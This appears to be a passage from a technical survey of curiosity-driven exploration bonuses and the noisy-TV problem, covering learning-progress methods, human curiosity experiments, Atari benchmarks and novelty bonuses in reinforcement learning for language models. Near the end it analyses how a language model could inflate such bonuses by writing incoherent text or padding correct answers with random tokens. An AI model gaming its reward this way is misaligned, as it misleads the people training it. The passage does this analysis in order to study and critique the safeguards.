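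The differences are large, but the test suited the method because the agent received exact object positions instead of images, and the researchers specified for its model which objects influenced each other. Their performance plots use only the best five of ten runs, and the standard errors for γ-Progress are large (3.57 and 5.29).

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues don't store an old model at all. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses a second network to predict how large the old model's error would have been. It works as follows:

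1. The dynamics model f, a forward model, predicts the next observation o′ from the current observation o and the action a. The agent computes the logarithm of the mean squared error, log MSE.
2. The agent stores the transition in a buffer. It puts o, a and the log error in a short queue, which holds 100 entries in the maze experiments.
3. Every N steps, the dynamics model trains on the buffer. The error model g trains on the queue and learns to predict the log error from o and a. The errors in the queue come from the dynamics model before this update.
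4. On later transitions, the reward is the old model's expected log error minus the new model's actual one:

r = g(o, a) − log MSE(o′, f(o, a))

The second network does much the same job as Schmidhuber's confidence network. An aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) also predicts its own error, but its reward is the actual error minus the predicted error, the reverse of LPM's. Both rewards average zero for noise once the networks have converged.

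#### What the logarithm does

With the logarithm, the reward depends on proportional improvement. In the earlier example, each update on the machine now earns ln(100/80), or 0.22. The first update on static earns 0.11 and the fifth earns 0.008, so the agent prefers the machine from the start. But an improvement from 0.01 to 0.008 also earns 0.22. The agent can therefore keep earning rewards on a mastered task for improvements too small to matter, until the network can't improve any further.

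It also affects how much the reward varies by chance. The error model predicts an average error, but the agent subtracts the error on a single outcome. If the dial's results follow a normal distribution, the reward for a press averages zero but has a standard deviation of 2.2, ten times the reward for an update on the machine. For static, the errors of 1,764 pixels average out, and the standard deviation is about 0.02. LPM should therefore give a steadier signal for a noisy screen than for a single noisy number. Testing an old and a new model on the same outcome would cancel most of the chance variation.

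New rooms could be a more serious difficulty. Suppose the agent has trained only in corridors when it finds the machine, and the error model predicts an error of 1 there too. The actual error is 100, so the reward is ln 1 − ln 100, or −4.6. As the error falls from 100 to 1, the agent earns back only that 4.6 if it spends the same number of steps there between updates. With discounting, it would have done better to stay away. Whether this happens depends on what the error model predicts for unfamiliar rooms. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues observed that the reward rose sharply when the agent entered a new region, so it doesn't seem to have happened there.

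#### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues describe their reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, meaning that more information gives more reward. The theorem they prove is weaker. Let p(θ) be the agent's beliefs about the model's parameters before it sees the data D, and let θ_D be the parameters that fit D best. They assume that the log-likelihood of the data is −c·log MSE(θ) plus a constant. The theorem then states that

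r = E[log MSE(θ)] − log MSE(θ_D) ≥ information gain / c

where the average E is over p(θ). The proof has three steps:

1. By the assumption, c·r is the log-likelihood under θ_D minus the average log-likelihood under the old beliefs.
2. The best fit has at least as high a log-likelihood as the average under the new beliefs.
3. The average log-likelihood under the old beliefs is at most log p(D). The information gain is the average under the new beliefs minus log p(D), so c·r is at least as large.

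This is a lower bound, so the reward can fall while the information gain rises. Suppose the agent considers two models, gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and then collects 100 results, for which c is 50. If the squared error of the more probable model is 63% lower than the other's, the reward is 0.10 and the information gain is 0.105 nats. If instead the squared error of the less probable model is 10% lower, the reward is 0.09, but the information gain is 2.02 nats, about nineteen times as much.

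The bound is also less useful for the noisy-TV problem, because it ensures that the reward for learning isn't too small, whereas the danger of noise is that the agent gets too much reward while learning nothing. The theorem's other part is more relevant. Under its assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, so the agent gets no reward from a source when it has nothing left to learn from it.

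However, the theorem doesn't quite describe the algorithm. The theorem averages over all the models the agent considered plausible, while the error model averages over the outcomes that a single model failed to predict.

Another theorem is meant to show that the second network is necessary. According to the theorem, a reward that compares θ_D with a single earlier set of parameters can be negative even while the agent gains information. That requires the earlier parameters to fit the data better than θ_D, but Hou and colleagues choose θ_D as the best fit. With that choice, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the second network to a saved copy of the old model.

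#### Tests

On noisy MNIST, the digit-prediction test described earlier, LPM's reward for both the predictable and the random transition reached zero after about 150 steps. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then the random transition earned more. EDT, which rewards frames far from those seen earlier in the same episode, gave the random transition a higher reward throughout.

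The agents explored a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, without extrinsic reward, and the results were averaged over ten runs. LPM visited the most places in both noisy versions, with 1,434 for the noisy wall and 1,340 for the action-triggered photographs. Without noise, EDT came first with 1,276, and LPM's reported average over all three versions implies that it visited about 1,269. Oddly, LPM explored more with noise than without it, which may reflect how much the results vary.

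Hou and colleagues also compared seven methods on the car in the valley, with and without the action that freezes it. The table gives the percentage of positions and speeds each method covered.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble (disagreement) | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
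| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 |

EME rewards large differences between successive states. LPM's score fell the least when noise was added, but four other methods scored higher without noise. LPM's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain because each method had only five runs, with a spread of 14.6 points for LPM and 5.0 for the ensemble.

Hou and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, so a rival's weak score may partly reflect the settings they used. AMA is especially sensitive to its settings. Hou and colleagues did not test latent Bayesian surprise (LBS) or VIME, which kept most of their coverage in a similar test by Mazzaglia and colleagues.

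LPM also had the best score in four of six comparisons on Atari, which tested three games with and without noise in the form of action-triggered photographs. The noise lowered LPM's score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and made almost no difference in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME had the best score in *Space Invaders* without noise, but scored nothing with it. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM earned a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed over 40 million to reach a comparable score. In a MiniGrid maze with deadly lava, LPM did about as well as ICM.

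### When measured progress misleads

Progress is hard to measure because it is a small difference between two large, noisy numbers. Suppose a source is as random as the dial but also follows a slow trend that the model can learn, so that each update lowers the average squared error by 0.1. The squared error of a single prediction has a standard deviation of about 5.7. To measure the improvement with a standard error of 0.1, the agent would need about 6,400 results before the update and as many after it. With fewer, it could not reliably tell whether the model was learning slowly or not at all.

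An agent rewarded for improving its predictions can give up on the things that take longest to learn. Kim and colleagues warn that this can happen when the old model, against which progress is measured, is too recent. The problem is worse if the error stays flat before it falls, as it might while a model with a memory learns the timing of a traffic light. Progress is zero during the flat period, so the agent has no incentive to collect the data that would lower the error. Random actions offer some protection. Oudeyer and colleagues' robot took them regularly, so it kept gathering examples of the harder sounds while it was focused on the easy ones.

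Forgetting has the opposite effect. If the network forgets the machine while the agent is elsewhere, its error may rise from 1 back to 50. The agent receives no penalty for this rise because it isn't there to measure the error. When the agent returns, it earns 49 for relearning the same thing. It can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that an agent should return to a task it is forgetting, or one whose rules have changed. Ordinary learning progress is negative while errors rise, so rewarding it drives the agent away from the task when it has most to relearn. They recommend rewarding the absolute value of progress, so that a change in either direction counts. They also cite an experiment in which people's exploratory choices rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of a rule change, then fell back as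 people adapted.

Absolute values make the agent more vulnerable to noise, however, because positive and negative chance errors in the measured progress no longer cancel in the long run. If the measured progress for static varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary reward averages zero, but the absolute one averages 0.8 forever. A designer who wants the agent to respond to forgetting therefore has to measure progress more precisely. Chartouny and colleagues acknowledge that learning progress has no standard formula and call for experiments that compare the existing ones.

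### Do people follow learning progress?

Hou and colleagues took inspiration from *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), in which 382 people played an online game where they guessed which foods cartoon monsters liked. On each of 250 trials, players chose among four families of monsters. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random preferences. The researchers told about half the players to learn as much as possible for a test, and gave the others no goal.

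Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices using the share of recent guesses that were correct and the change in that share. For over 70% of players, a model with both fitted better than a model with only one. Players guided mainly by progress spent less time on the random family than players drawn mainly to difficult tasks, and were more likely to master all three rules (64% against 35%). This doesn't prove that following progress caused the better learning, since people who master a task also experience more progress on it.

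The average weight on progress was only slightly positive in both groups (0.06 to 0.08) and varied widely between players, so many people's choices depended little on progress or even went against it. The group told to learn spent 37% of its time on the random family, more than the 25% expected by chance, while the other group spent 23%. The instruction to learn seems to have made people more persistent with a task that nobody could learn.

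Other studies support a role for learning progress. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer in an environment while they were making more progress there (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*). They also watched 102 children play a game of finding hidden characters, and the children preferred activities that were newer and offered more progress (*Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, 2024). In an eye-tracking pilot by Kim and colleagues, twelve adults looked more at lifelike robots than at random or repetitive ones, but the researchers consider the pilot too small for firm conclusions.

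Modirshanechi and colleagues found that randomness can hold people's attention. Their 57 participants moved through a network of images by clicking on one of three disks, and each had to find an image worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs five times. At one point in the network, a disk led to one of 50 images at random, and from there two of the three disks led to another random image. Two of the three prize images were so unlikely to be reached that everyone kept finding the third, which was worth a different amount to different participants.

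Participants who had found the 2-franc prize had good reason to look for a better one. They spent much of their time among the random images, and their searches didn't get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some who had found the 4-franc prize also kept visiting the random images, although they had nothing more to gain. They probably didn't do this because they were unable to find the way back, since at least three-quarters of the participants could later draw each link on the main path to the prize.

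A model in which people seek rarely visited states explained these choices better than models in which they seek surprise or information gain. In the last round, it predicted over 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% for guessing. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect the same result for measures of learning progress, which they class with information gain. But their model has about 30 parameters, and they describe it as a summary of the data more than a theory of how people think. The task is also more like switching channels than watching static, because it has only 50 images and they repeat. A novelty bonus would therefore eventually fade, though probably not within a short experiment.

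The studies also differed in feedback. Ten and colleagues told players after every guess whether it was correct, so their progress was easy to notice. Modirshanechi and colleagues' participants made no explicit predictions and received no such feedback. People may follow progress when they can see it and novelty otherwise, but neither experiment tested this.

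## How much do these bonuses help in practice?

Researchers who propose a bonus usually test it with their own choice of agent and training time. On Montezuma's Revenge, Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-counts scored an average of 3,439 after 100 million frames, while Burda and colleagues' RND averaged 8,152 after about two billion frames with a different learning algorithm. We can't tell from these two scores alone whether the bonus, the algorithm or the longer training made the difference.

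### One agent and one budget

*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) removed these differences by testing every bonus with the same agent, Rainbow, for the same 200 million frames. Rainbow is an improved version of DQN that, among other things, replays a stored transition more often if its value estimate for that transition was badly wrong.

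The researchers compared four bonuses: pseudo-counts from CTS, pseudo-counts from PixelCNN, ICM and RND. They also ran Rainbow with two exploration methods that use no bonus: ε-greedy and NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights and learns how much to add. All games used sticky actions. The researchers tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, then ran it with the same settings on 60 Atari games. The table gives the final scores on the seven games that combine hard exploration with sparse reward.

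| Game | ε-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | RND | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −35.9 | −1.8 | −15.7 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
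| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,555 | 1,646 |

All four bonuses helped a great deal on Montezuma's Revenge, but the gains didn't carry over to the other six games. On Gravitar, every bonus lowered the score by more than a quarter. There were some differences in speed, which the final scores don't show. After 50 million frames of Private Eye, ICM averaged 12,156 and ε-greedy 128, but by the end ε-greedy had caught up.

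Across all 60 games, RND scored higher than ε-greedy in 25 and lower in 34, while CTS scored higher in 18 and lower in 41. Many of these gaps are small enough to be luck, since each score averages five runs, but some are large in either direction. For example, RND lowered the score on Up'n Down from 38,976 to 22,559, and CTS raised the score on Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028. NoisyNets beat ε-greedy in 44 games, although it did worse than any of the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge.

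Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five easier games, and both still helped on only a few games besides Montezuma's Revenge, so the choice of tuning game doesn't explain this pattern. When they extended training to a billion frames, scores on most of the hard games levelled off or fell, and only RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge.

### What this implies for earlier results

With the same agent and budget, RND's lead over CTS on Montezuma's Revenge shrinks to about 3%. So most of the apparent progress between the two original papers probably came from the learning algorithm, longer training and other changes to the agent.

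A better learning algorithm can also make the bonus unnecessary. In Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments, DQN with the PixelCNN bonus and the mixed Monte Carlo update scored 1,356 on Venture, while Rainbow scores 1,592 with no bonus. Plain Rainbow also scores higher than DQN with the bonus on Gravitar (1,999 to 859) and Private Eye (26,039 to 15,807). These comparisons are rough because training times and game settings differed. But researchers had classed the games as hard because DQN failed on them with ε-greedy exploration, and a better agent no longer fails on them.

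Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's replay makes the bonus redundant. By often replaying the experience of reaching an important state, an agent can learn the way there without an extra reward for returning, even if it rarely reaches that state. Burda and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their agent used PPO, which discards old experience, and RND raised its scores sharply on Venture and Private Eye. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that bonuses add little to Rainbow on most Atari games, but weaker evidence about other agents.

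The benchmark may also be unfair to RND, because it used only RND's reward formula. Burda and colleagues had changed more than the reward, for example by letting the return from the bonus continue past "game over". Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge that the omitted techniques were critical to RND's original score, but they expect the techniques would help other bonuses too, and left that test to later work.

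Sticky actions were the only randomness the researchers added. ICM's score on Montezuma's Revenge was little more than half of RND's, perhaps because sticky actions make the edges of rooms unpredictable for a forward model. The benchmark had no version without sticky actions, so it could not confirm this explanation.

### A VAE bonus with a language model's advice

More recent studies use VAE rewards outside Atari, usually on a smaller scale. Quadros and colleagues combine Klissarov and colleagues' KL bonus with advice from LLaMA 3.2, a language model. After each step, a program describes the objects in the agent's view and the task in words. It then asks the language model to rate, from 0 to 10, how much the new state helps with the task. The total reward is

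r = r_ext + β_VAE·r_VAE + β_LLM·r_LLM

The KL term is meant to lead the agent to unusual views, and the rating is meant to lead it to useful ones. The task was the 8-by-8 version of DoorKey in MiniGrid. The A2C agent received an extrinsic reward only when it reached the goal, and the reward was smaller the longer it took.

Plain A2C failed to learn the task. With the KL bonus, average reward reached 0.2 to 0.3, and adding the language model's rating raised it to 0.3 to 0.4. Each average comes from only three runs. One agent with the KL bonus alone did best, with rewards often near 0.7, while another earned almost nothing. Of the three agents that also received the rating, two reached 0.3 to 0.5 and one stayed below 0.2. A single lucky run could reverse the order, so the experiment doesn't establish that the language model helped. Quadros and colleagues also show no learning curve for the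 rating alone.

The experiments included no unpredictable inputs. A language model could in principle rate a TV as useless for finding a key, which the KL term can't do. But the agent adds the language model's reward to the KL bonus, so a low rating wouldn't cancel the bonus for watching the screen.

### Curiosity for a simulated vehicle

Chakraborty (2025), in *DREAMer-VXS*, uses a KL term to help a simulated vehicle explore unknown buildings. The vehicle measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 360 directions. A VAE compresses these readings, and a recurrent network, which has a memory, predicts the next code. Together they form a world model, in which the agent can practise on imagined journeys. The curiosity reward is

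r_int = 0.5·KL(q(z|h,o)‖p(z|h))

where h is the network's memory and o is the new observation. This is essentially the reward of latent Bayesian surprise (LBS), so it can pay for random outcomes indefinitely if the code describes them.

The extrinsic reward isn't sparse. The vehicle earns 10 points for every square metre it newly maps, and loses 50 for a collision and a small amount for each step. Chakraborty trained it for a million steps in a map of rooms and corridors. The table compares DREAMer-VXS with a version that has no curiosity reward and with two baselines, SAC and TD3, which are standard algorithms that learn without a world model.

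| Agent | Return | Exploration score | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 275.4 | 88 | 21% |
| SAC | 290.1 | 125 | 18% |
| DREAMer-VXS without curiosity | 295.3 | 130 | 11% |
| DREAMer-VXS | 315.8 | 210 | 9% |

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the bonus, which raised the return by 7% and the exploration score by 62%. The exploration score is hard to interpret because it exceeds 100, even though Chakraborty defines it as a weighted percentage of the map explored. Each figure is an average over 100 test episodes, but we can't tell from it how much the results would vary if the agent were trained again.

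Chakraborty tested unpredictable inputs only on vehicles that had finished training. Random errors in the distance readings lowered DREAMer-VXS's performance by 8% and SAC's by 23%. In a map with five to eight randomly moving obstacles, DREAMer-VXS collided in 14% of episodes and SAC in 41%. These tests can't show whether the curiosity reward would have drawn the vehicle towards noise during training.

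The formula suggests that a randomly moving obstacle could distract the vehicle from exploring. Suppose one number in the code describes where the obstacle has moved, and the model can narrow that number to a tenth of the spread it expected. Even if the model's expectations are as good as they can be, the KL term then averages ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The vehicle would receive a reward of 1.15 per step for watching the obstacle, as much as for mapping 0.115 square metres of new floor. At ten steps per second, this could easily compete with the reward for exploring once most of the building is mapped.

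### Improbable text as static

Reinforcement learning is now also a common way to train language models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards it if the answer is correct. On hard questions almost every attempt fails, so the reward is sparse. Training also tends to make the model repeat a few familiar approaches, and several teams have tried to prevent this with a novelty bonus.

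A language model is already a density model for text, since it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word). Using surprisal as a bonus therefore takes little extra compute, but random text keeps earning a high bonus, as static does on a noisy TV. If a model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the surprisal is 11.5 nats per token, and training doesn't lower it. Ordinary text might average 0.5 nats. The model can produce this noise itself at any time, without having to find a TV. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about bonuses based on perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal per token), which a model can inflate by writing incoherently.

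#### A cap and a schedule

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting. They turned each response into a hash code, as *#Exploration* does with game frames, but most responses ended up with the same code or neighbouring ones. They then used the average surprisal per token, B, under the model in training. To discourage improbable nonsense, they capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward r:

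total reward = r + ω·min(|r|/κ, α·B)

Here α scales the surprisal, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that falls during training.

A model with four billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems, averaged 48.2 across four sets of competition problems without the bonus and 50.6 with it. The gain depended heavily on the schedule for ω, the bonus's weight. With a constant weight, the average was again 48.2, so the bonus gave no benefit. A linear decline gave 48.7 and a cosine-shaped one 49.7. The best result, 50.6, came from keeping the weight high at first and then removing the bonus abruptly.

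This is the clearest measured effect of a safeguard in these studies. With the constant bonus, the randomness of the model's output kept fluctuating and training didn't settle. That resembles the behavior of an agent that never leaves the TV, but we can't tell from the scores whether the text became incoherent or just more varied.

The researchers didn't vary the cap in their main experiments, and it may protect less than it seems to. Their training algorithm, GRPO, generates several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two wrong responses each score −1 and receive bonuses of 0.05 and 0.20. Their totals are −0.95 and −0.80, which GRPO turns into −1 and +1. The more improbable wrong answer is then reinforced as strongly as a correct answer paired with a wrong one. The cap does prevent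 random text from earning a larger bonus than any other response that reaches the limit.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards improbable reasoning steps and adds a penalty that keeps a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating the reward.

#### Rewarding only correct answers

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) give the bonus only to correct answers, so pure nonsense gets no bonus. They measure surprisal with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and average it over the 100 most surprising tokens. Each correct response gains or loses up to 0.2, depending on how its surprisal compares with that of the other correct responses to the same question.

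The researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. It solved 29% of the problems at least once without the bonus and 36% with it. Ordinary training had made the model less likely to propose a tentative idea or abandon a failed approach, and the bonus partly restored both habits, which suggests that it rewarded useful variety. Results on the puzzles were mixed. With the bonus, the share solved fell from 79.5% to 46.0% on one type and rose from 53.5% to 66.7% on another. The researchers also report the bonus model's results from the point in training where it did best on mathematics, which may overstate the bonus's benefit.

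A model could still get around the safeguard by solving the puzzle properly and inserting 100 random tokens to raise its novelty score, since responses can run to 25,000 tokens. Maniparambil and colleagues don't report that this happened. Their full-scale comparison has no version that also rewards wrong answers, so the effect of the safeguard is unknown.

#### Rewarding only wrong answers

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the bonus only to wrong answers, where the ordinary reward provides the least guidance. It applies random network distillation (RND) to text, using the predictor's error to measure how unfamiliar a response is.

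Applying RND after every token worked badly. Five responses of 253 to 701 tokens would produce 2,434 training examples, most of them short fragments from the start of a response. Gao and colleagues therefore score each complete response once.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With four numbers, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 47.4%. On easier school mathematics, it rose only from 80.8% to 82.5%. They also report a 22% improvement on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but this is a relative gain, from 9 correct answers out of 30 to 11.

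With this bonus, worthless text can earn a reward directly. The bonus is at most 0.5, and the program adds it after GRPO has adjusted the ordinary rewards. If one response in a group of five is correct, each wrong one has an adjusted reward of about −0.5, which the full bonus roughly cancels. If all five are wrong, their adjusted rewards are zero, and the bonus encourages the most unfamiliar ones whether or not they make sense.

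The bonus also doesn't fade the way RND's normally does, because the program rescales the errors in each batch so that the largest becomes 0.5, even if they are all tiny. Only an added factor, 40/(40 + n), reduces the bonus as training goes on. Gao and colleagues found that a much slower decline or a much larger bonus lowered accuracy.

They also tested restricting the bonus to wrong answers. On an easier version of Countdown, accuracy was 67.1% without a bonus, 69.4% with a bonus for all responses and 70.7% with a bonus for wrong ones only. Adding the bonus after GRPO's adjustment instead of before raised it to 71.3%. Accuracy varied by roughly two percentage points between runs, which is about the size of the first gain and larger than the other two.

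*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists RND bonuses and extra weight for improbable but correct answers among the exploration methods for language models. Choosing between them would require comparing them on the same model and questions. It would be simpler to test directly for static by shuffling the words of an ordinary response and measuring the bonus the result receives.

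### What the test environments leave out

In most tests of the noisy-TV problem, researchers add the noise to the environment, for example as a screen in a maze or a button that shows random photographs. This noise is easy to control, but it can hide part of the view or stop the agent from moving, so the agent may explore less for reasons other than attraction to the noise.

Unplanned noise may be harder to notice than noise added on purpose. Burda and colleagues noticed the unpredictable room edges in Montezuma's Revenge because their agent kept walking between two rooms, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the relocating banks in Bank Heist in a similar way. Nobody has surveyed the Atari games for such noise, so when an agent with a bonus scores poorly, the cause could be noise, poor tuning or a bonus that isn't needed.

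Few studies vary the type of noise while keeping the agent and the task the same. Savinov and colleagues compared static with sets of 3, 10 and 30 pictures, and *Curiosity in Hindsight* compared three sources of randomness in one maze. Hou and colleagues tested Learning Progress Monitoring with a noisy wall and with random photographs, but also changed where the noise appeared and whether the agent could trigger it. Experiments rarely vary how long a picture stays on the screen, although that could determine whether a filter based on slow changes removes it.

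The gap in the evidence is widest for the VAE's KL bonus. Klissarov and colleagues don't specify the randomness they used, and Quadros and colleagues used none. A basic experiment would run the same agent in the same maze twice, once with a TV that shows ten pictures and once with a TV that shows static. In theory, an idealised VAE's KL term keeps rewarding the agent for watching the ten pictures and stops rewarding it for watching static, while an exact count bonus does the reverse.
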